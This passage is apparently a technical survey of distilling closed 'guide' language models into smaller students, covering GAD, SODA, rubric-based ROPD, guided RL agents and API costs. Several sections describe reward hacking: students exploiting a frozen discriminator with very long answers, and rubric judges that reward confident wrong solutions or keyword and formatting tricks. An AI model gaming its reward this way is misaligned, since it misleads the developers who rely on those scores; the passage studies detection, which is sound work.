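The largest student scored 52.1, slightly higher than its guide's 51.7, but this is weak evidence that the two models are equally able. GPT-4o writes a reference answer to each prompt, then rates both that answer and the model's from 1 to 10. *SODA* explains that the reported score is the model's rating divided by the sum of the two ratings, times 100, so 50 means the two answers were rated equally. If the reference answer gets 8, the student's score means a rating of about 8.7 and the guide's about 8.6.

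The scale also gives nearly the same score to models that differ greatly in ability. On the Vicuna prompts, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before any training and GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9, so these scores cannot show that training closed the gap between the two models.

The experiment may have favoured the student in two ways. The Microsoft team chose the version of each student that GPT-4o scored highest, as long as its answers were an acceptable length. The student's answers were also longer, averaging 439 tokens to the guide's 329, and the instructions asked GPT-4o to consider the level of detail. The human raters never compared a student with the guide.

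Two models can have similar average scores even when one beats the reference answers much less often. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter student with GAD and used a different judge. The student scored 48.4 and the guide 51.2, but the student's answers beat the reference answers on only 25% of the prompts, compared with 53% for the guide's. On Dolly, the figures were 8% and 49%.

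The choice of judge matters too. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GAD training with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and had three open models judge the same answers. Averaged over four sets of prompts, the GAD student scored 48.7, 42.6 and 45.1 with the three judges. Its lead over imitation was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points, compared with about 1.7 in the original experiment. GAD seems to produce better chat answers than imitation, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

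### Where a reward for resemblance stops

Ma and colleagues prove that an ideal discriminator, trained on the student's current answers, would give the reward

r(x, y) = log( πᵍ(y | x) / π(y | x) ) + c(x).

The constant c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO cancels it out. What remains is high for answers that the guide writes more often than the student does. Suppose the guide solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. Grouping all answers into right and wrong, and leaving out the constant, gives these rewards:

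| Student's success rate | Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.10 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.29 | +0.69 |

The reward strongly favours correct answers when the student is weak. This preference disappears once the student is right as often as the guide, and reverses if the student becomes more accurate. Averaged over the student's own answers, the reward equals −KL(π ‖ πᵍ), so GAD approximately minimises the reverse KL divergence, which a trainer cannot calculate without the guide's probabilities. Removing the guide's wrong answers beforehand would raise this limit on the student's accuracy, as it does in imitation.

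An ideal discriminator would have penalised the 14-billion-parameter student for writing answers a third longer than the guide's, but real discriminators are less exact. The student's slightly higher chat score may therefore reflect a difference that training against the discriminator did not remove.

The ceiling also depends on the discriminator continuing to learn. In one experiment, the Microsoft team trained a discriminator on answers from a student that had finished its warm-up, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. A frozen discriminator compares the guide with an old version of the student, so its reward does not flatten out as the current student approaches the guide. Its training data also probably contained no answers that long, so it had not learned to give them low scores.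 In normal GAD training, the discriminator would have been trained on these answers at its next update and could have learned to score them lower. The team saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps of normal training.

If the student briefly stops making a certain mistake, the constantly updated discriminator is no longer trained on examples of it and may not penalise it when it returns. Ma and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and drew half of each discriminator batch from it. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD, depending on the student and the judge.

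Cui and colleagues also found that the discriminator learns to separate the guide's answers from the student's, while GRPO needs differences in score among the student's own answers. For a given average student score, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all eight student answers score the same. Throughout one training run, about 8.5% of groups had very little spread in their scores. Spreading the scores out during training and then enlarging the bigger gaps raised the 3-billion-parameter student's win rate against the reference answers from 25% to 45%.

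### SODA

*SODA* (April 2026) removes the discriminator altogether. Before training, the student writes one answer to each prompt, and the trainer pairs it with the guide's stored answer. After a warm-up on the guide's answers, the student learns from these pairs by direct preference optimization, which always treats the guide's answer as the better one. The loss for each pair is

−log σ( β log[π(yᵍ) / π_w(yᵍ)] − β log[π(y₀) / π_w(y₀)] ),

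where y₀ is the untrained student's answer, π_w is the student after warm-up, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the student near π_w. All probabilities are conditional on the prompt. The loss falls as the student makes the guide's answer more likely and its own old answer less likely.

SODA requires no more from the guide than GAD does. It trains faster and uses less memory because it doesn't train a discriminator or generate new answers at every step. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on eight H100 GPUs took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory.

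Across four students and four sets of prompts, SODA beat GAD's GPT-4o score in 14 of 16 comparisons and tied in one, with an average lead of 0.9 points. The researchers took GAD's scores from the original paper instead of rerunning it. The SODA students also always chose the most probable next token, while the GAD students sampled with some randomness. This difference could account for part of such a small lead, so the saving in time is a much stronger result than the gain in quality.

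The rejected answers worked best when they came from the student before training. Replacing them with another model family's answers lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.0, and using deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered it to 47.7. Fresh answers from the partly trained student lowered it to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when the researchers collected them. The method assumes that the guide's answer is always better, and this becomes less accurate as the student improves. The researchers expect the same problem with students of about 72 billion parameters or more, whose answers may rival the guide's even before training.

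SODA's reward does not stop at resemblance, because it compares the guide with a fixed snapshot. Applying the result from Ma and colleagues to SODA's loss gives an ideal student of

π ∝ π_w · (πᵍ / π₀)^(1/β),

where π₀ is the untrained student. With β = 0.1, training raises the ratio between guide and untrained student to the tenth power. Suppose the guide solves a problem 60% of the time, the untrained student 20% and the student after warm-up 40%. The ideal student would solve it almost every time. But if the guide solves it 50% of the time, the untrained student 60% and the student after warm-up 55%, the ideal student would solve it only about 2% of the time. SODA would thus exaggerate the guide's weaknesses along with its strengths. The preference stage lasts for only one pass through the data, so real students should stop well short of either extreme.

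### Rubrics written by the guide

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. In rubric-based distillation, which Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, call ROPD, the guide writes a new rubric for each prompt in training:

1. The guide writes four answers to the prompt, and the student writes eight.
2. The guide reads all twelve and writes 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The instructions ask for merits that the guide's answers show and the student's lack.
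3. The guide marks each of the student's answers against the criteria, without seeing its own answers or knowing who wrote the one it is marking.
4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, and GRPO updates the student.

One problem asks for a number n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. No such n exists, because the expression is always odd. An incomplete but coherent attempt met criteria worth 17 of 22 points, for a score of 0.77. An attempt that invented a derivation and ended by guessing 337 earned 5 of 22, or 0.23. When the guide instead gave each attempt a single overall score, they received 0.70 and 0.55, a much smaller gap.

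ROPD needs far more calls to the guide than GAD or SODA. It makes about 13 per prompt, most of them during training, when the student's answers become available. Hong and colleagues estimate that a full run costs about 1,500 dollars. In return, the developer doesn't need an answer key, a discriminator or the guide's token probabilities.

They compared several methods with GPT-5.2-chat as the guide and Qwen3-4B as the student. The table gives pass@1 in percent with the student's thinking mode switched off, so the student doesn't reason at length before answering.

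| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 24.2 | 20.8 | 35.7 |
| GAD | 27.5 | 23.3 | 36.0 |
| Guide gives one overall score | 62.5 | 56.6 | 36.3 |
| ROPD | 65.0 | 58.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 80.8 | 67.1 | 78.7 |

Most of the gain in mathematics came from having the guide judge the student's answers. Judging with a rubric added only two or three points over judging with a simple overall score. The student also had much of the necessary ability already. With its thinking mode on, it scored 70.4% on AIME 2024 before training and 75.4% after training with ROPD. A weaker student, Gemma3-4B, improved only from 6.7% to 10.0% with thinking off. On GPQA's science questions, no method closed much of the gap.

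Hong and colleagues suggest that GAD did poorly because its discriminator could easily tell the untrained student's mathematics from the guide's, and so gave similar scores to all the student's answers. The comparison also ran GAD at a much smaller scale than Microsoft had. All the reinforcement learning methods trained on about 17,000 problems in batches of 32, while Microsoft's original GAD runs used 200,000 prompts in batches of 256. The comparison did not include SODA.

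A rubric based on a single guide answer worked worse than one based on no guide answer. With one answer instead of four, the student's AIME 2024 score fell from 65.0% to 47.1%, while a generic rubric written from the problem alone gave 60.8%. A single answer probably leads to criteria that penalise other valid methods, so the rubric would again reward the student for resembling the guide.

### What a judge can and cannot reward

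A judge's reward has no built-in penalty for outperforming the guide. A student's correct proof can meet every criterion even if the guide would never have written it. On AIME 2025, the ROPD student with thinking on scored 68.8% and its guide 67.1%, although that difference is only half a problem on a 30-problem test. But if the guide cannot detect what makes one answer better than another, both get the same reward. A rubric drawn from the guide's own strengths is also unlikely to include a merit that the guide lacks.

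The student also inherits the judge's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Over many samples the noise tends to average out, but the bias does not. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions to a problem and 97% of wrong solutions that confidently claim to have checked the result. Reinforcement learning would then favour those wrong solutions, even if the judge rejected most other errors.

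Comparing the training judge with a stronger one can reveal this. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge's scores kept rising while a stronger judge's scores turned downwards. The researchers interpret this as exploitation, because a judge that was too generous by a constant amount would not make the scores diverge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. A panel this strict will give lower scores from the start, so the warning sign is a gap that widens during training.

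Hong and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the ROPD student's answers exploited the rubric, for example with keywords or formatting tricks, and that this happened mainly early in training. They attribute the low rate to a heavily weighted criterion in each rubric that checks whether the final answer is correct. But their printed instructions require only that the answer address the question and have the right form, and they forbid criteria that require it to match a guide's final answer. In the example about 2024, the guess of 337 earned all five points for stating a final answer.

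In mathematics, a test with known answers will reveal whether the student has learned to get high scores from the guide without giving correct answers. Open-ended work may have no such test, and if the guide is already the strongest available model, the developer can't check its scores against a stronger one. Models from other companies or human experts can re-grade a sample of the answers, though other models may share some of the guide's biases.

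## Guides for agents that act in an environment

A guide can also help train a student that acts in a game, a simulated home or a robot's workspace. The student is often a tiny neural network that cannot process text. The environment shows whether the student succeeded, so training needs no judge, but success may be too rare to learn from. An agent that moves at random will seldom pick up a key, carry it to the right door and open it. A large language model can supply the knowledge that keys open doors, although it may lack information about the game's layout, controls or special rules.

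The guide needs a description or picture of the situation, and the trainer has to turn the guide's reply into a training signal for the student.

### Rewarding goals that the guide suggests

In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), the guide suggested goals for agents playing Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. At each step, a program described what the agent could see, and the guide, OpenAI's Codex, suggested things to do next, such as chopping a tree. Another program described what the agent then did. If that description was close enough in meaning to a suggestion, the agent earned a reward, but only once per goal in each episode (one attempt at the game). The game itself gave no reward.

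These agents unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than 3, and agents rewarded for a hand-made list of sensible goals unlocked 9. About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and possible at that moment. Its omissions were harder to make up for than its bad suggestions. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent earned nothing for making one and could miss the skill.

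### Imitation that fades

*Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used advice on actions instead. In most of its tasks, the agent had to unlock a door in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. Each decision passed through four steps.

1. A program fills in a text template, for example to say that the agent sees a red key, a blue key and a blue door.
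2. The guide, ChatGLM-turbo, chooses one of five skills and an object, such as "pick up the red key".
3. A ready-made routine for that skill works out the next move. If the red key is on the left, the move may be "turn left".
4. The trainer sends the same prompt several times and counts the answers, which gives an estimate of the guide's probability for each move.

The student then minimises

L = L_RL + λ · E[KL(πᵍ ‖ π)],

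where L_RL is the usual PPO loss and λ sets the strength of imitation. The average runs over states from the student's own play, as in DAgger. With only a few possible moves, a handful of text answers is enough to estimate the guide's whole distribution, which is impossible for long texts.

Suppose the door opens only with the blue key, which is on the right, but seven of the guide's ten answers recommend the red one. Zhou and colleagues observed this kind of mistake. The student turns left or right with equal probability, and it goes on to open the door 90% of the time after turning right and 10% after turning left. Let π and πᵍ be the student's and the guide's probabilities of turning right. The two parts of the loss then push the student's raw score for "turn right" by

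- π(1 − π) × (0.9 − 0.1) = +0.20 from the reward
- λ(πᵍ − π) = λ(0.3 − 0.5) = −0.20λ from imitation.

With λ = 10, the guide's mistake easily outweighs the reward. With λ = 1, the two pushes cancel, and with λ = 0.1, the reward wins. If λ never changes, training settles at these values:

| λ | Chance of turning right | Chance of opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 35% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
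| 0.1 | 92% | 83% |
| 0 | 100% | 90% |

Following the guide's advice would open the door 34% of the time. If all ten answers had recommended the red key, any λ of 0.8 or more would have taught the student never to turn right. Asking the guide several times therefore limits the harm when its advice is uncertain. It also sped up learning in one of the MiniGrid tasks, where probabilities estimated from repeated answers worked about as well as the guide's actual token probabilities.

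A λ of zero is best in the table only because the student can already finish the task. At the start of training, it fails whatever it does, so the reward provides no training signal and imitation provides the only one. This is the reason to start with a large λ and reduce it later.

The fading term comes from *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018), where the guide was a smaller network already trained on the same 30 tasks. The term's weight adjusted automatically and was close to zero after 2 billion steps. The student went on to score 56.9, compared with the guide's 39.7.

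Zhou and colleagues reduced λ from 10 to 0.1 over 1,000 training rounds, held it there until round 2,000 and then set it to zero. Of the four schedules they tried on the task with coloured keys, only this one worked. Holding λ at 0.1 until round 2,000 failed, and so did lowering it steadily from 10 to zero. They suggest that a student's behaviour becomes unstable when guidance ends, and that a period of weak guidance eases the change.

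The table shows how often each agent completed its task. The skills-only agent used the same ready-made skills as the guide but had no guide.

| Task | Guide alone | PPO | PPO with skills only | Guided student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple key | 100.0% | 10.1% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Key and lava | 54.6% | 5.0% | 85.1% | 90.9% |
| Coloured keys | 46.8% | 6.6% | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| Two exits | 37.2% | 1.9% | 98.0% | 93.1% |
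| Robot picks up an object | 62% | 0% | 12% | 69% |

The student outperformed its guide on four of the five tasks, even though its network in the grid worlds had only about 24,000 parameters. But on two tasks, the skills-only agent finished slightly ahead of the student after more than 10,000 rounds of training. In the grid worlds, the guide mainly made learning faster. On the robot task, which used a different guide (Vicuna-7B), the student also finished far ahead of the skills-only agent.

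### Imitation that does not fade

In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Vision Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Luu and colleagues (2025) showed the guide an image instead of a text description. Gemini 1.5 Flash first located the agent and its target, then gave a probability for each move, such as 0.8 for turning left. Their method, LVLM2P, adds the same imitation term as before but keeps λ fixed. In four MiniGrid tasks, PPO needed 2.56 times fewer samples on average with the guide than without it. On the task they used to test different values of λ, 0.01 worked best, and success fell once λ rose above 1.

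LVLM2P's original guide succeeded about 96% of the time alone, so the student had few mistakes to copy. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) tested LVLM2P with a much weaker guide, Qwen3.5-27B. On the LavaGap task, where the agent has to cross a wall of lava through a gap, the guide alone scored 0.083 and PPO scored 0.945, but the LVLM2P student scored 0. Some of the harm may have come from having the guide give its advice as probabilities. In a card game, the guide reasoned correctly that it should play a 3, but then gave that move a probability of 0.2 and an illegal move 0.8.

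Permanent imitation can also hold a student back when the guide is reasonably good. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) compared language-model agents in simulated homes, an online shop and science experiments. Students trained with fixed-weight guidance had an early lead, but it gradually shrank and they stayed near the guide's level. Students continued to improve if their guidance ended. The method uses token-level signals from the guide, so it would need changes to work with a closed one.

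Training can become unstable when guidance ends. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), a paper on defending computer networks, points out that the reward may favour a different strategy from the guide's, even if both work. The student then has to unlearn part of what it copied.

The trainer can use the student's reward, rather than a fixed schedule, to decide when guidance ends. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), the robot's guide gives advice often while the student is stuck and less often as the student's rewards improve. The researchers switched guidance off when the average reward passed 3, because students that were still stuck stayed around 2.

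### Asking only when the student is uncertain

SAGE, the method that Bonetta and colleagues propose, asks for advice only in states where the student is unsure what to do. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the student's policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s) / log(number of actions).

A student choosing among four possible moves has an uncertainty of 0.96 if it gives them probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and 0.12 if it gives them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. When the uncertainty is above a threshold, which was 0.75 on most tasks, the guide receives an image and names one move, and the student makes that move.

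The trainer then updates the policy with PPO on the moves that the student chose, and with supervised fine-tuning on the moves that the guide chose. The value network trains on both sets of moves, because the rewards come from the environment whichever model chose the move. As the student becomes more confident, it calls the guide less often, so the amount of imitation decreases without a preset schedule.

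The guide answered on 1.2% to 13.3% of steps in six of the seven environments. The table gives the student's average score over three runs, each taken at its best point. The student acted alone in situations it had not trained on.

| Task | PPO | Guide alone | SAGE student |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (avoid holes in the ice) | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| EZPoints (make 12 from two cards) | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
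| CardMaze (match suits) | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Fetch (pick up a named object) | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 |
| GoToDoor (find a named door) | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 |
| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.150 |

The student clearly beat both PPO and its guide only on CardMaze, where the agent earns a reward for picking the right one of four cards five times in a row. Random choices achieve this once in 1,024 tries. Students trained by DAgger on the same guide's answers, without learning from any reward, scored 0.993, so the reward was not essential for surpassing the guide. Students may surpass the guide because it names the right card more often than any other but rarely five times in a row, and a student trained on many such answers learns to give the most common one.

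Bad advice can hurt a student even when it seldom asks for help. In LavaGap, the guide answered on only 2% of steps, yet the student did worse than one trained with PPO alone. When the guide gave random moves, the student scored 0. Copying a bad move makes the student more confident in it, so it may stop asking before it has learned anything useful. The guide's mistakes could be very basic. In one FrozenLake example, it judged the square below the agent to be safe and recommended moving there, but that square was the only hole nearby.

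To try to limit this damage, Bonetta and colleagues weighted each of the guide's moves by exp(A / 0.5), where A is the move's estimated advantage. A move with an advantage of +0.4 gets a weight of about 2.2, and one with −0.4 gets 0.45. The weighting did not consistently help. Until the student has succeeded at least once, the value network has little basis for telling good advice from bad.

Removing the imitation loss lowered scores to about zero or below on every task in the comparison, even with a rule-based guide in place of Qwen. This is weaker evidence for the value of imitation than it seems, because an untrained student is unsure almost everywhere and the guide therefore makes nearly every move. PPO ignores those moves when it updates the policy, so without the imitation loss the student has almost nothing to learn from.

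With imitation restored, students trained with the rule-based guide learned three tasks that PPO did not. After 5 million steps, PPO still scored at or near zero on FrozenLake, EZPoints and CardMaze, while the guided students had perfect or nearly perfect scores of 0.997, 10 and 1, respectively.

Besides the student's uncertainty, the guide's uncertainty or the importance of the moment can determine when to use advice. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024) gives advice less influence when the guide is uncertain. It measures that uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the guide's network, which a closed model does not allow. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Yan and Yang, 2025), GPT-4o read recordings of a partly trained agent, picked out the decisive moments and suggested better moves. The trainer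 stored these moves in a table, and the agent used them whenever it reached the same states again. In the video game Pong, this raised the average score from 0.3 to 0.4. Adding rewards from GPT-4o at those moments raised it to 0.8.

### Copying successful episodes, then learning from reward

*ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova et al., 2026) trains language agents of 5 to 50 million parameters from random weights. Each student learns to read and write only the language of one environment. In Crafter, the students write their reasoning before acting. In WebShop, they search for a product that meets a request. In Alfworld-Dialogue, they ask about missing details, such as where to put an object, before carrying out household tasks.

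A larger language model, the guide, first plays each environment, and the trainer keeps only its successful episodes. The same filtering can make a student better than its guide at mathematics. The student then learns to reproduce the guide's response at each step from the instructions and recent history. In Alfworld-Dialogue, a 10-million-parameter student trained on about 63,000 steps completed 67.2% of the test tasks by copying alone, nearly matching its guide's 67.9%. A larger student, with 50 million parameters, completed only 41.0%.

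The student then practises with PPO. Sorokin and colleagues compare training on reward alone with a version that also continues the imitation. The second version keeps the student's language close to that of a frozen copy made before PPO began, and periodically retrains the student on the guide's responses, using the guide's token probabilities where they are available and plain text elsewhere.

| Environment | Reward alone | Reward and continued imitation |
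|---|---|---|
| Crafter, achievements out of 22 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| WebShop, tasks completed | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Alfworld-Dialogue, validation tasks completed | 93.3% | 83.3% |

The guides reached 12 achievements in Crafter and completed 70% of tasks in WebShop. The students' figures in these two environments come from training, so they do not show how well the students would do on new tasks. Alfworld-Dialogue is a better test because it includes 134 unseen tasks. On these, students trained with reward alone averaged 74.4% over three runs, 6.5 points above their guide but well below their own 93.3% on the 60 validation tasks.

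Continued imitation helped in two environments and hurt in the third, possibly because it applied to different parts of the response across environments. In Alfworld-Dialogue, the students wrote only commands and questions, so imitation acted directly on their decisions and could keep them making the same choices as the guide. In Crafter, much of the imitation applied to the reasoning the student wrote before each action. The student repeated the marker that introduces an action in 72% of its responses without continued imitation and in 3% with it, but the student without it had also trained for longer.

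A 12.6-million-parameter version that takes the Crafter screen as input improved much more with practice. It averaged 8.96 achievements after copying, 18.48 after 50 million decisions with reward and continued imitation, and 19.19 after a billion. GPT-6 Astra scored 16.90 on a text version of the game, under different test conditions and without this training.

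## What guidance costs and what closed models allow

The cost of a guide depends mostly on how many times a method queries it and on whether the developer can send those queries before training begins. For N queries, the bill is

C = N · (t_in · p_in + t_out · p_out),

where t_in and t_out are the average numbers of input and output tokens per query, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. Querying the guide during training also adds a waiting time of about

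W = U · τ,

where U is the number of updates that wait for the guide and τ is the time until the last reply for an update arrives.

### A stored set and a live guide

According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 costs 16 dollars per million input tokens and 80 dollars per million output tokens. It generates text up to 2.5 times as fast as usual. Standard speed should cost less, so the sums below are on the high side.

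Suppose a developer buys 200,000 answers, as many as Microsoft used for GAD. If prompts average 100 tokens and answers average 329, as GPT-5-Chat's did in that experiment, the set costs about $5,600. If the guide instead judges or finishes every attempt the student makes, a run of 1,000 updates, with 128 problems per update and eight attempts per problem, takes just over a million queries. Each query might have 400 tokens of input, since it includes the student's text, and 200 tokens of output.

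A strong guide also generates reasoning before it answers. Fable 5.2 has no setting to turn this off, though it may skip the reasoning on simple requests. Anthropic charges for all reasoning tokens as output, even when it does not return them, according to its developer documentation page *Thinking*. The table shows the effect of 1,000 reasoning tokens per query.

| | 200,000 stored answers | Guide queried at every update |
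|---|---|---|
| Queries | 200,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Input tokens | 20 million | 410 million |
| Visible output tokens | 66 million | 205 million |
| Cost without reasoning | $5,600 | $22,900 |
| Cost with reasoning | $21,600 | $104,900 |
| Cost with reasoning, five training runs | $21,600 | $524,300 |

The last row matters because developers seldom find good training settings on the first try. They can reuse a stored set repeatedly, but a live guide has to respond to new text in every run. Waiting 20 seconds for the last reply in each update also adds more than five and a half hours over 1,000 updates, during which rented processors may stand idle. The trainer can avoid the wait by working on one batch while the guide handles another, but the student then learns from text written by a slightly older version of itself.

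A cheaper guide greatly lowers these costs. ROPD, in which the guide writes and applies marking criteria, makes about 13 calls per problem, or 221,000 in one pass through 17,000 problems. Hong and colleagues put the cost of a full run with GPT-5.2-chat at 1,500 dollars, less than a cent per call. Long answers raise the cost. The 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its small R1 models would cost about 345,000 dollars at the Fable price, not counting any answers that failed the filter.

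Discounts also favour the stored set. A personal wiki page, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Opus 4.8*, lists two for that older Claude model: 50% for batch requests, whose answers arrive later, and up to 90% with prompt caching, which reuses the provider's earlier processing of the same opening text. A developer collecting answers in advance can usually wait for a batch, but live guidance has to arrive before the student's update can finish. Prompt caching suits a live judge that reads the same instructions thousands of times, but it lowers only the price of input. In the example with reasoning, input accounts for about 6% of the live guide's bill, so even free input would barely reduce it.

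### How often each method has to ask

A developer can buy the guide's text in advance only if the query does not depend on what the student has just written. The methods differ widely in this respect.

| Method | Queries to the guide | Earliest time to send them |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, GAD and SODA | At least one per prompt | Before training |
| LUFFY | At least one per problem, until a solution is correct | Before training |
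| Guide-GRPO | One list of hints per problem | Before training |
| PPO++ | One opening for a share of the attempts | Before training |
| AggreVaTeD | One completion per attempt, and some openings | Mostly during training |
| ROPD | About 13 per problem | Mostly during training |
| SAGE | One on 1.2% to 13.3% of steps in most environments | During training |
| DAgger on text | Up to one per token in every round | During training |

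In the 2023 experiments on film reviews, PPO++ worked best when the guide wrote 20% of the openings, or 200 per 1,000 attempts. A developer could store all of these beforehand. At AggreVaTeD's best setting, the guide wrote 1,000 completions per 1,000 attempts, plus either 800 or 200 openings, depending on which of the paper's conflicting descriptions is right. The developer cannot buy completions of the student's own text in advance.

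This is a strong reason for a developer with little money to choose openings over completions. PPO++, which uses the cheaper form of guidance, also scored higher than AggreVaTeD in those experiments.

### Spending a limited number of queries

Researchers in reinforcement learning studied advice budgets long before guides were language models. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, let one game-playing agent advise another a fixed number of times in StarCraft and Pac-Man. They found that the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the student received it. One of their rules saves advice for states where the choice of action matters most, measured by

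I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

In the pen problem, choosing between "2" and "3" has an importance of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Choosing between "so" and "thus" earlier in the sentence has an importance of almost zero, so advice there would be wasted.

A closed language model does not return Q, so the developer would have to estimate it from completions. A few completions of each option are enough to tell 90% from 10%, but reliably telling 55% from 45% takes several hundred of each. Searching for the best moment to ask for guidance could therefore use up the whole budget.

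The student's own record is a much cheaper signal of when to ask for help. A developer could query the guide only for problems the student always fails. Based on Duc and colleagues' counts from early in training, that would be nearly 63% of problems with Llama-3.2-3B, about 23% with Qwen2.5-7B and less than 8% with Qwen3-4B. These shares fall as the student improves. Agents can apply the same idea to single steps by asking only when they are uncertain.

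Developers can also save the guide's replies and reuse them when the same situation recurs. This works well in a small grid world, where an agent may face the same door hundreds of times. In text generation, saved replies can rarely be reused once the student has started answering, because its answers to the same prompt soon differ by at least a word.

Another option is a weaker guide that costs less per answer. If the strong guide costs c times as much, the developer can buy c answers from the weak one for the price of one. With success rates of p_s and p_w, the weak guide is more likely to yield a correct solution when

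1 − (1 − p_w)^c > p_s.

Suppose an attempt by the strong guide costs three times as much as one by the weak guide. On a problem that the strong guide solves 40% of the time and the weak one 20%, three weak attempts produce at least one correct solution 49% of the time, so the weak guide is the better purchase. On a harder problem, where the strong guide succeeds 10% of the time and the weak one 2%, three weak attempts succeed only 6% of the time, which is less than one strong attempt.

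Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested this trade in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*. They used about the same amount of computation on two Gemma 2 models, which gave them three solutions from the 9-billion-parameter model for each one from the 27-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's solutions covered more problems and were more varied, but more of them reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Students trained on them still did better on reasoning tests. The researchers also compared Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro at equal total API spending, with 35 Flash solutions for each Pro solution, and the cheaper guide again produced better students. These were mathematics problems with known answers, so a check could discard most of the weak guide's mistakes. Without such a check, the additional solutions would bring many more errors into the training set.

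### What plain text leaves out

Recovering a closed guide's token probabilities through repeated sampling is expensive. To have a 95% chance of seeing a token of probability p at least once, a developer needs about 3/p samples, which means 3,000 queries about a single state if the token's probability is one in a thousand. At the Fable price, with 200 input tokens and one output token per query, those queries would cost about 10 dollars, excluding any reasoning tokens. A 500-token answer has 500 such states, so repeating this at every state would cost about 5,000 dollars.

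When the guide and student use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, the mismatch causes less trouble with a black-box guide than with a white-box one, because the trainer can split the guide's answer again with the student's tokenizer. The mismatch still matters when a method cuts the guide's text. Eight tokens from the guide may become ten for the student, and a cut in the middle of a word can leave the student continuing from text it would never produce alone. Cutting at the end of a word or sentence avoids this.

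AggreVaTeD assumes that the guide continues from exactly the text the student wrote, but many closed models are chat systems, which write a new reply to a message. The developer has to ask for a continuation in words, and the guide may first restate the problem or correct the student's mistake without saying so. Such a correction would make the student's last step look better in the final score than it was.

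### Answers without the reasoning

The reasoning that a guide's owner withholds may be the most valuable part of the guide's output. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning, and a different model writes the summaries that developers can request. By default, most recent Claude models return an empty reasoning field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which Claude can use later in the conversation but developers cannot read. Some of these models may also refuse to include their internal reasoning in the answer.

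Anthropic measured how much a student model benefits from training on full reasoning rather than summaries, according to Xu Chao's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Training on summaries instead gave a score of 71.8%.

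The student with summaries therefore failed on 28.2% of tasks, about 44% more often than the student with full traces, which failed on 19.6%. According to jc-aiwiki, Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on this test. If the test conditions were similar, using summaries instead of full traces roughly doubled the student's gap to its guide, from 8 points to 17.

Yet 71.8% is a high score, so hiding the reasoning does not make a guide's text useless for training. Measuring how much the student learned from the summaries would require its score before training, which these two figures don't include. The test covers long programming tasks, where a guide may try several approaches before settling on one. A student may lose much less without the reasoning when it is sorting complaints, where the answer is a single label.

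### Models that change or disappear

The owner of a closed guide model can change or withdraw it at any time. OpenAI shut down the GPT-3 models of the early 2020s in January 2024, so nobody can use its API to repeat the 2023 experiment that had GPT-3 as the guide. This is a particular loss because the experiment ran each method only once.

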